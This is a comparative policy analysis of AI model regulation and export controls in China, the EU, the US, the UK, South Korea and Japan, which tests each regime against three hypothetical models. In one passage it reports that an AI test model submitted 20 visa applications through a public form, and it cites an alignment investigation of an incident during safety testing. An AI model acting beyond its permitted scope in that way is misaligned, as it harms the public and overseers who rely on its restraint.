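The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, but would only restrict exports of technology that uses AI to search for software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists two more proposed bans, on the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data and the core technology of agents serving critical infrastructure, national defense or core government work.

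For ordinary commercial models, much depends on how the model reaches foreign users. A MOFCOM spokesperson said the test was whether restricted technology moves out of China (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xinhua). The table applies the spokesperson's answers to a model on the proposed restricted list.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Foreign customers use it through an API, app, website or hosted software | Not an export of the model |
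| A lightweight version runs on users' own devices | Not an export of the model |
| The developer installs the model locally in a foreign country | License needed |
| The same, but on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic license or similar, if the risk is fairly controllable |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic license or similar |
| Someone exports technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

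In the first row, China has adopted the position that BIS held for years and that Commerce abandoned in its order to Anthropic. MOFCOM would not treat it as an export if a Chinese company served a restricted model to US customers from a server in China. The fourth row resembles the 2025 US license exception, which let American developers keep weights in their own foreign data centers.

The second row is harder to explain, because a model that runs on a foreign user's phone has left China. MOFCOM presumably thinks that a version small enough for a phone reveals little of the underlying technology.

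### Registration before licensing

The comment period on the proposed catalogue changes ended on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version. But a registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. Under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), a company must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete.

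Registration covers transfers of ownership, licenses to use Chinese technology abroad, and changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. The company names the recipient and the destination, describes the technology and its purpose, and estimates the price. The announcement specifies no approval step or penalty.

The clause on foreign control closely fits the Manus deal, at least if the technology was still in China when Meta bought the company. If the draft becomes final, a similar sale might need an export license as well as an investment review. Either way, MOFCOM would learn of the sale before the buyer announced it.

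This reporting duty prepares for a license requirement, a sequence the US never managed. The ministry said in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that it wanted to find out what companies planned to export and to guard against risks in the meantime. After a few months of registrations, the ministry should be able to tell which entries are too broad. Companies have to disclose deals under a list that may still change.

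### Whether China restricts open weights

No Chinese rule adopted or formally proposed in 2026 appears to impose a general ban on publishing model weights. The October draft treats publishing a restricted model as an export, but the authorities would approve it more or less as soon as the developer filed. Once the weights are public, they fall outside the controls.

The draft could still stop some releases. Automatic licensing presumably doesn't extend to prohibited technologies, so a developer could not publish a model trained on the country's most sensitive data. A strong open model that is good at finding software flaws is a harder case, because officials would have to decide whether publishing it also exports the restricted technology for finding flaws, or even the prohibited technology for writing malicious code. The ministry has not resolved this in its public answers.

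So far, open releases have continued. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after registration began. Neither Moonshot nor MOFCOM appears to have said whether the company registered. It is unclear whether it had to, because the form asks for the recipient and an open license is granted to everyone.

If every restricted model needs a license before publication, even one granted automatically, MOFCOM could also make the license harder to get later without writing a new control. Webster argued in August that official statements routinely pair openness with control, and the draft does the same by requiring a license but granting it automatically.

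### Motives, official and otherwise

MOFCOM says the revision is routine, targets no country, and will leave most Chinese AI technology free to export. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times say that China used to depend on imported technology and now has some of its own to protect.

Outsiders have long suspected that China's export controls are also meant for retaliation. The Congressional Research Service's *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* warned that Beijing could use them this way, and that doing so could backfire by making China a riskier place to do research. The TikTok entries of 2020 support this suspicion. The 2026 draft fits it less well, because the draft barely restricts foreigners' access to Chinese models, and a retaliating government would presumably cut that access.

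### Filing a service before launch

The CAC's rules concern what a service shows the Chinese public. Since March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilize people have had to register them within ten working days of starting the service. They submit the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment and a description for publication.

The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 15, 2023, extend this duty to chatbots and image generators with the same potential influence and add a security assessment. The measures call this filing rather than licensing, but in practice it is closer to a license than anything the US or the EU requires before an ordinary launch. A provider submits its documents to the provincial internet office, which passes them to the CAC after a first review, and companies normally wait for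 the result before opening the service to the public.

The application includes the security assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A technical standard of February 2024 explains what the assessment should show:

- people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data and find at least 96 percent acceptable;
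- the model gives acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of 1,000 or more test questions;
- it refuses at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample that it should answer.

The last requirement keeps a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. Most of the listed risks concern content, such as challenges to the political system, discrimination, and violations of privacy or copyright, so a model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into computers.

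The CAC counted 302 filed generative AI services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later. The total is presumably much higher now. Apps that only call a model already on file register with the provincial office through a simpler process, so these figures understate the number of AI products on the market. The CAC has also turned its attention to particular uses of AI. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that in late 2025 the regulator was planning rules for AI services that imitate human companions.

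### Triggers without a compute figure

Neither system sets a threshold in training compute. The generative AI measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to them. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model with more than 10^26 operations for internal use without filing it, whereas California's law would already apply to the developer of such a model.

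The 2020 export entries describe kinds of technology and set no minimum size. MOFCOM says most entries in the October draft have technical indicators, and the indicators for computing clusters may well include hardware figures. The known criteria for models are different. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) cites a model's ranking, and the proposed bans depend on training data and intended use.

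A test based on ranking has much the same strengths and weaknesses as other tests of ability, but it updates automatically, because a model would drop off the list as others passed it. MOFCOM has promised to remove outdated technologies anyway. The drawback is that a developer's obligations could change because a competitor released a better model.

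## The United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan base their export control lists on a common list that they negotiate with 39 other governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members include the United States and Russia but not China. The common list has no entry for AI models, and the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan do not appear to have added one to their own lists. Of these three, only South Korea requires developers of very large models to report to the government.

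### How the common list works

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is voluntary and cannot punish a member that ignores its control list. Governments propose changes to the list, their technical experts discuss them during the year, and a plenary meeting in Vienna adopts the agreed ones each December. Every member has to consent, so one government can block a new entry. Each government then writes the adopted changes into its own law, as the EU does in its yearly update of Annex I, and decides for itself which exports to license.

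The public-domain exemption is one of two general exclusions that limit the list's control of AI models. It would keep freely downloadable weights outside any new entry, and the EU list has the same exemption. Copyright alone does not take an item out of the public domain, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's briefing slides, *Changes made to the lists 2012-2016*.

The other exclusion covers mass-market software, which anyone can buy through ordinary retail channels and install without much help from the supplier. (Encryption has separate rules.) This exclusion does not apply to technology, so if model weights count as technology, as BIS held in 2025, a company that sold copies of its weights online could not use it.

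### The intrusion-software entry

In 2013 the members added an entry on "intrusion software", which is the closest the list comes to covering AI models that are good at hacking. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* recounts how the Arab Spring had exposed repressive governments' use of Western surveillance products. The drafters wanted to restrict companies like FinFisher, which sold spyware to secret police.

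Wassenaar members defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and which also extracts or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. The entry controls products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. According to an early article in Just Security, negotiators said they did not want to control malware or exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), because security researchers often use these for legitimate work.

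Researchers were still alarmed. A security auditor's tools also install intrusion code and communicate with it, and Just Security doubted that anyone could separate the two in practice. *Wassenaar public comment*, a paper on Dartmouth College's website, objected that the definition covered common and essential programming techniques. The control on technology was probably the worst part, because a researcher in Texas might have needed a license to explain a new flaw to a colleague in Berlin, while criminals could exploit the flaw in the meantime.

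BIS proposed a US version in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments, many of them raising these problems. It gave up on the draft, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists the three main changes they agreed in December 2017:

- the entry now refers to "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase than the original;
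- technology that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack is exempt;
- so are products limited to basic software updates.

SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* still found the wording too broad. BIS finally issued its rule in October 2021, with a license exception for most destinations. The exception does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission.

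The table applies the amended entry to several items. The first four rows use examples from the Wassenaar slides, and the last two are an interpretation of the wording.

| Item sent abroad | Does the entry cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Commercial malware that police use to search a suspect's computer secretly | Yes |
| Commercial software for testing a network's defenses by attacking it | Yes |
| Open-source software for the same purpose | No, because it is in the public domain |
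| A malware sample or a report of a flaw | No |
| The private weights of a general model that is good at hacking | Probably not |
| The private weights of a model that a company modified specifically to write undetectable malware | Arguably yes |

The last two rows differ because the entry covers only products "specially designed or modified" for the purpose. Claude Mythos 5 can do far more than write exploits, so its developer could say it was not specially designed to write them. The entry therefore leaves out the most capable models but could cover a much weaker one fine-tuned for crime.

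The history also suggests that this process could be too slow for AI models. The United States took eight years to put a working rule in place after the members agreed on the entry, while open-weight models now match the hacking skills of closed ones within months.

### AI models and the parallel lists

The common list has long included "neural computers" and neural-network chips, but these entries describe hardware. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updates on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, but does not mention AI models. No member is publicly known to have proposed an entry for them, but negotiations are confidential, so a proposal could have failed without outsiders hearing of it. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

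Adding model weights to the Wassenaar control lists would require Russia's consent. Getting that consent has become a problem for sensitive technology generally since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In a 2025 memorandum that KPMG (2025) reposted, the European Commission attributed the limited changes to the international lists partly to Russia's behavior.

Like-minded governments have responded by adopting similar controls under their own laws. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The UK added national entries in April 2024, including PL9013, which the UK government's *NTE 2025/13* (2025) later adjusted. In September 2024, BIS imposed controls on certain quantum computers, chipmaking machines and 3D printers. It also created a license exception for exports of these items to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a commercial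 reason to adopt such controls.

The practice has since spread to advanced computing. The UK's latest update was due to take effect on December 1, 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) separates the changes that Wassenaar members agreed in 2025 from controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing, which it puts under the UK's "wider international commitments". The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the EU's September update also went beyond the collective decisions by including additional commitments that member states had accepted within the arrangement.

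Countries could adopt parallel controls on model weights in the same way, and Russia could not block them. But one country would have to adopt them first, and the United States removed its own control-list entry for weights in November. Parallel controls also work best on products that few countries make. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States together supply much of the world's chipmaking equipment, but some of the strongest open-weight models come from China, which would not take part.

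### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides it into three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for the most advanced models, and wider duties for high-impact AI in sensitive fields such as health care. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under more than one track.

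The government's decree applies Article 32's safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet criteria based on risk. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the system must use AI technology at the most advanced level, and its risks must be capable of seriously and widely affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. The EU's presumption, by contrast, rests on compute alone.

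The operator of a covered system must:

- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
- set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents;
- submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

It does not need the ministry's approval before training or launch.

The act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if it meets a size threshold, such as an average of a million Korean users a day. The representative's tasks include submitting the safety results.

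Article 32 is more likely to apply to foreign developers than to Korean ones. If a company in Seoul trained a model that uses 30 billion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens, the 6ND formula gives 2.7 × 10^24 operations, less than 3 percent of the threshold. Korean officials reportedly said in January that no model, Korean or foreign, yet met all the conditions. The ministry does not appear to have named one since, although at least two models had probably passed 10^26 operations by mid-2025. The extra criteria may therefore matter more than the compute threshold, and they leave the ministry considerable discretion.

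Enforcement is weak for now. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists grounds for a fine including disobeying a corrective order, refusing an inspection and failing to appoint a representative. A developer that submitted nothing under Article 32 would apparently risk a fine only if it then disobeyed a ministry order to comply.

Even that fine is unlikely before January 22, 2027. The US International Trade Administration describes a grace period of at least one year, during which the ministry will generally put off investigations and fines except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry refused to suspend the obligations themselves. The duties are therefore already binding, but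 a company that neglects them faces little risk of punishment. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* accuses the government of neutralizing its own law by delaying the consequences and narrowing its reach.

A developer that meets all the Article 32 conditions must report to the Korean government but needs no license to train or release its model. The separate Foreign Trade Act covers exports and follows the Wassenaar list. Sending weights abroad should not normally require a license, unless the weights reveal technology that Korea protects for other reasons.

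### The United Kingdom: export lists and company takeovers

UK law requires a license to export items on the strategic control lists, which combine the Wassenaar entries with British ones. None of the entries appears to cover model weights.

End-use controls can still apply to unlisted items. The UK government can require a license if an export may help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or if it may go to the armed forces, police or security services of a country under an arms embargo. The UK has applied the second of these, the military control, to China since May 2022. A London developer could therefore be required to get a license before sending model weights to a Chinese police laboratory, while the EU's military clause may not cover China.

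The National Security and Investment Act concerns the ownership of companies. Since January 2022, a buyer has had to notify the government before acquiring more than 25 percent of the shares or votes in a company that works in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. The 2021 regulations limit the AI category to three uses: identifying or tracking people, objects or events; advanced robotics; and cybersecurity. A company developing a general chatbot would not clearly be covered, but one that adapted the same model to find software flaws would be.

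The buyer has to wait for approval. Officials have 30 working days to approve the deal or open a full review. A deal completed without the required approval is void, and the buyer can face a fine of up to £10 million or 5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Officials can also review purchases of assets, including intellectual property, although buyers don't have to report these. In July 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. That deal involved no shares, so the government could presumably block a sale of model weights too. This gives the UK some of the power that China used against Meta's purchase of Manus, and it may be more practical than the export lists for stopping a transfer of weights.

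### Voluntary testing and the Manchester Compact

The UK government learns about new models mainly through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests them before and after launch. The arrangement dates from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing, according to *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*. AISI has no legal right to see a model and cannot delay its release. Its influence comes from its expertise, which companies seem to value, and from what it publishes.

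On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
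- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Britain wants to agree the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. AISI is to publish details of proposed standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. So far the plan has no compute threshold, reporting deadline or penalty. The G20 includes China, which is not a member of Wassenaar, but it also includes Russia and works by consensus, so its members may agree only on general principles.

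Britain has no AI bill to put the aims into domestic law. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced them. In December, Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British bill.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is still before Parliament, would bring data centers under the UK's cybersecurity rules and require the organizations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an attacker stole a model's weights from a British data center, the operator might have to tell the government, even though the developer would not have to.

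Currently, a developer in the UK does not have to report a model and normally needs no license to train it, release it or send it abroad.

### Japan's two statutes

Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) enforces. Article 25 requires permission to provide listed technology to someone abroad or to a non-resident in Japan. Japanese law counts computer programs as technology, so the uncertain status of model weights matters less than in the United States. The list follows Wassenaar's, with some national additions, and does not appear to include AI models. METI can also require a license for an unlisted item that may be used in weapons.

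Japan's version of the deemed export rule depends mainly on residence and foreign influence, whereas the US rule depends on citizenship. A foreigner becomes a resident after six months in Japan or on taking a job at an office there. Since May 2022, METI has also required permission for transfers to residents under strong foreign influence, including Japanese citizens. If weights were on the list, a French engineer employed by a Tokyo laboratory could normally work with them freely, but the laboratory would need permission to share them with a Japanese colleague who received a large income from a foreign government.

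Japan's rules exempt technology that is already public and transfers made to publish technology. A Japanese developer could therefore post its weights online without a license even if METI added private weights to the list. US regulations are less clear about whether officials can intervene just before a release.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, set up a national headquarters under the prime minister to plan research and encourage the use of AI. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures. Officials can investigate cases where misuse of AI has violated people's rights and respond with guidance and advice.

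The act has no compute threshold. A developer in Japan can train a model with more than 10^26 operations and release it without reporting it or getting a license. Refusing to answer officials' later questions about the model might breach the duty to cooperate, but the act sets no fine or other penalty for doing so.

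## Three example models under each regime

Suppose a US company with annual revenue above $500 million makes three models. It offers them in the United States, Europe, Britain, South Korea and Japan, but not in China.

- Model A took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The company keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet.
- Model B took 4 × 10^25 operations, and the company posts the weights for anyone to download.
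- Model C took 10^24 operations. The company trained it on answers that A wrote, keeps the weights private, and finds that C is very good at breaking into computers.

The comparison includes the two abandoned US rules as if they were in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the reporting rule in 2024 and adopted the license requirement for model weights in 2025.

### Model A: large and closed

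If the company decides on February 1, 2027, to start training A in March, it has to notify the EU AI Office by February 15. California and New York require it to publish a safety framework, but not to announce a particular training run. The EU AI Office is therefore the first government body with a legal right to be told about this American model. Under the 2024 proposal, BIS would have received a notice on April 15, after training had begun.

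Before release, the company publishes the documents that the two states require. If it has signed the EU code of practice, it also sends the AI Office a report on A's risks. If South Korea's science ministry decides that A meets the Korean risk criteria, it may want the results of the company's risk assessment. None of these authorities has to approve the launch. The US federal government can ask for up to 30 days with A before trusted partners get it, but the company can refuse. In practice, officials may have more say. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House called participation voluntary.

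Under BIS's long-standing interpretation, selling access to A abroad needs no license, and since November 19 the company can also send the weights to most foreign customers without one. Under the 2025 rule, it would have needed a license to give the weights to a company from outside the 19 listed places. A might now be exempt even under that rule, because the exemption depends on the best published model. A would qualify if matching Kimi K3.1 Pro would take more than 3 × 10^26 operations.

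Suppose a thief copies A's weights and nobody is hurt. A signatory of the EU code has five days to report the theft, while California requires no report. The federal position changed in October, after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling companies to report rogue behavior and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force called this an obligation, but Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement.

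The reporting system does not exist yet. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that a defense undersecretary, Emil Michael, will build it to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The government has 120 days from the task force's first meeting on October 15, until February 12, 2027, to settle its approach. The task force would clearly want to hear about the theft of A's weights, but a company that did not report it might not be breaking any federal law on AI.

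### Model B: published weights

B falls below the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and South Korea, and US export controls do not apply to it because it is published. The federal review does not seem to cover it either, because the process that officials worked out with companies in August applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). B would also have been too small for the two abandoned US rules to cover.

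In the EU, B is a model with systemic risk, and publishing the weights does not exempt it. The company must notify the AI Office before training, then test the model and reduce its risks before releasing it. If attackers later use B to shut down a hospital, the company may have to report a serious incident, though it could first learn of the attack from the news because it cannot see who runs its model.

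The company could avoid the EU duties by clearly excluding the European market. But if its license forbids passing copies to Europeans, B may no longer count as published under US rules, which would make it subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). B would still need no export license for most destinations, but BIS could impose a license requirement by sending the company a letter.

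### Model C: small and good at hacking

C is below every compute threshold that triggers safety duties. In the EU, the company has only the basic duties for general-purpose models, unless the Commission designates C as a model with systemic risk.

The EU result also depends on how the company made the training data. Suppose C has 20 billion parameters and trained on 8.3 trillion tokens, all written by A, which puts each token through 200 billion parameters. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

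2 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.3 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

C's EU total is then 4.3 × 10^24, well below the threshold. But text that the company discarded also counts. If A generated three times as much text and the company kept the best third, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, and the same duties would apply to C as to B.

The 2024 reporting proposal would not have covered C. The 2025 license requirement would have added A's training compute to C's, for a total of about 3 × 10^26 operations. It would therefore have covered C, unless C qualified for the exemption for models no better than published ones.

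Among the current US rules, only the June 2026 order tests for the cyber abilities that make C dangerous. The company can ask whether those abilities make C a covered model and, if so, offer the government early access. If the company published C's weights instead, even this voluntary review would apparently not apply. The only compulsory federal power that clearly applies to C is a letter from BIS, because the military-intelligence rule that Commerce cited against Anthropic covers any item subject to the EAR. The intrusion-software entry might also apply if the company had specially tuned C to write such software.

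Under China's October draft, a Chinese developer with a similar model might need a license to export the technology for finding software flaws, though it could still serve users abroad from within China.

If someone uses C in an attack, no AI law clearly requires the company to report it, although the task force's demand applies to "all SI companies". The victims may be a better source of reports. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) says the task force discussed getting critical sectors to report attacks that use AI.

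### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Trigger | Regulated act | Who gets the information | Power to stop release | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US export controls on models | End use, end user, or a letter to one company | Transfer abroad or to a foreign person | BIS | Over foreigners only, though the June order took two models offline for everyone | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison; civil fines; export bans |
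| US chip rule, November 2026 | More than 12 million TPP of remote computing power for companies from China and other listed places | Shipping the chips or changing their use | BIS | None over models | Same as above |
| US testing framework | Classified level of cyber ability | None; companies volunteer access | NSA and other agencies | None on paper | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Developing and releasing a model | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
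| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | The public and the Department of Financial Services | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | Supplying a model in the EU | AI Office | Can restrict, withdraw or recall | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Dual-Use Regulation | End use; no entry for weights | Export from the EU | National authorities | Exports only | Varies by member state |
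| China, export catalogue | Listed technology; a draft adds large models | Moving technology out of China | MOFCOM | Exports only | None named for the new registration duty |
| China, service filing | Ability to influence public opinion | Launch to the mainland public | Cyberspace Administration | Yes, in practice | Penalties under other laws, or suspension of the service |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus risk criteria | Operating a system that affects Korean users | Ministry of Science and ICT | No approval step | Up to 30 million won |
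| United Kingdom | End use; no entry for weights | Export; testing is voluntary | AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | Exports only | None for withholding a model from testers |
| Japan | End use; no entry for weights | Export | METI | Exports only | None under the AI Promotion Act |
| US reporting rule, proposed 2024 | More than 10^26 operations in a training run, or a large cluster | Training, or owning the cluster | BIS | None | Civil and criminal; no amounts in the draft |
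| US weights license, 2025, never enforced | At least 10^26 operations, unpublished weights | Exporting the weights | BIS | Exports only | Same as other US export controls |

### Transfer, supply and disclosure

BIS regulates transfers to foreign persons, the EU regulates supply to its market, and California and New York mainly regulate disclosure.

If the company keeps A for its own use, BIS has no foreign sale to license, and the EU duties probably don't apply unless the internal use counts as supply. California's law still applies, and the company must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using A internally. If the company instead sells A everywhere except Europe, the AI Act doesn't apply, but the company's position under US law stays the same.

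Only BIS rules could apply to hiring a French researcher in San Francisco, and only if model A is on the control list or named in a BIS letter. Selling a copy of the weights to a company on the Entity List would break US export law, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act restricts who may buy a model.

Each approach therefore misses some risks. Export controls do nothing about a dangerous user inside the United States. The EU cannot regulate a model that stays out of its market, even if people elsewhere use it to attack European companies. California lets a developer release a dangerous model as long as the developer describes the risks honestly and follows its own framework.

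### A license order against an allied regulator

The June 2026 order covered every foreign national, including those at the EU AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A similar order on model A would block all three unless Commerce licensed or exempted them.

In June this did not yet put two laws in conflict, because the AI Office could not compel access until August. A Commission spokesperson had already said that once its powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The office can now request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The AI Act does not appear to excuse a provider whose own government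 forbids the access.

The company would almost certainly obey the US order. Its executives could go to prison for defying it, while an EU fine would come later and the company could challenge it in court. The EU's strongest sanction, taking the model off the European market, would have no effect, because the US order would already have removed it.

Some options could avoid the conflict. The June letter restricted access to the models, so Anthropic could probably still have answered written questions about them. The AI Office can also appoint independent experts, and a US citizen working in the United States could test the model without a license, though sending detailed technical findings to Brussels might also raise export questions. The office would probably negotiate first in any case. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the office prefers "technical compliance dialogues" to formal powers as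 an initial step.

Secrecy could cause a less visible conflict. If the NSA gives the company classified results about A's hacking ability, the company cannot share them with the AI Office, even if they are the best evidence about a risk that EU law requires the company to assess.

A US order would end AISI's access without putting the developer in breach of British law, because Britain has no legal right to test models.

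### What happened to allied access in 2026

The EU was seeking access to Mythos before the order. Commission officials planned to meet Anthropic in San Francisco on May 28, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Digital Today reported that Anthropic told the EU it needed US government approval to provide the model, so the EU also raised the matter with the administration.

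Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model in early June, and the US order came days later. The EU probably lost this offer rather than a tool it was already using, because Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* shows that the two sides were still settling the terms for secure use. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) nonetheless describes the EU as losing its access. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) found that early testers such as Cisco and Dragos, by contrast, kept the preview version.

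The Commission responded on June 14. *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (News.at, 2026) reported that the Commission was examining the practical consequences for European users and said such measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission also called the order another example of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Commerce's first exemptions, on June 26, did not cover allied governments.

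AISI was testing Mythos 5 soon after Commerce withdrew the order. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), examines an incident during those tests in July. ENISA didn't get access to the model until September 10, ten weeks after the order ended, so the order explains only a small part of its delay. ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

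Britain had more serious trouble in September, though it involved no license order. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Later that month, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that a British official confirmed this. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems first and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier, so either US testers had already finished testing it or officials had not applied the policy consistently.

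The administration had dropped the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The informal request had the same effect as the June license order, but there was no letter for a court or Congress to examine.

Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. Former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity overall than its US counterpart, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more such decisions, because the US government treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see early testing by allies as an attempt to govern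 American technology from abroad.

It is reasonable for the US to test a model first if the wait is short, because officials may want to fix any flaws the model finds in US systems before they share it. This does not justify excluding AISI altogether, because the institute may find dangers that US testers miss.

A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee might have helped AISI in September, when Washington was only making a request, but it would need an explicit exemption from export controls to survive another order like the one in June.

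### Shared thresholds and shared reports

A common compute threshold would mostly change the treatment of model B. If the EU adopted the American figure of 10^26, its systemic-risk rules would no longer cover B or most of the largest models of recent years. If California adopted the EU figure, B's developer would have new duties there. C would not be covered under either threshold.

Even if governments set the same threshold, they would get different results for the same model unless they also agreed on how to count operations. C's total is 10^24 operations for the training run alone, 4.3 × 10^24 under the EU guidelines if the company keeps every answer, and about 3 × 10^26 under the 2025 US rule.

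Even a well-designed common threshold could go out of date, as Wassenaar control lists do, if several governments have to approve every change. Separate thresholds give some protection against mistakes, because one government's rules can cover a model that another's miss.

Mutual recognition would let a developer use one report in several places. No government appears to have formally proposed this for AI models, but some groundwork exists. Christoph describes an international network for AI measurement and evaluation that is developing shared approaches to testing and documentation. Its members include the EU, the US, Britain, Japan and South Korea. He argues that if EU enforcement produces useful information in a portable form, other regulators can build on it. That could save work for the AI Office's small evaluation unit as well as for companies.

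The reports do not yet match well enough for regulators to accept each other's. An EU report on model A covers biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation, while the US framework measures only hacking ability. The US government could learn a lot from the EU report, but the EU could not accept a US cyber assessment in its place. Companies would also worry about sending details of their security to more governments, any of which could leak them. A regulator that relies on another country's tests also depends on that country to keep sharing the results, which Britain and the EU had good reason to doubt in 2026.

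The G7 countries have discussed a narrower idea, a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced models. It could give allies a more reliable route to testing than case-by-case requests. Chatham House warns that it would also increase fears of a security gap between members and non-members.
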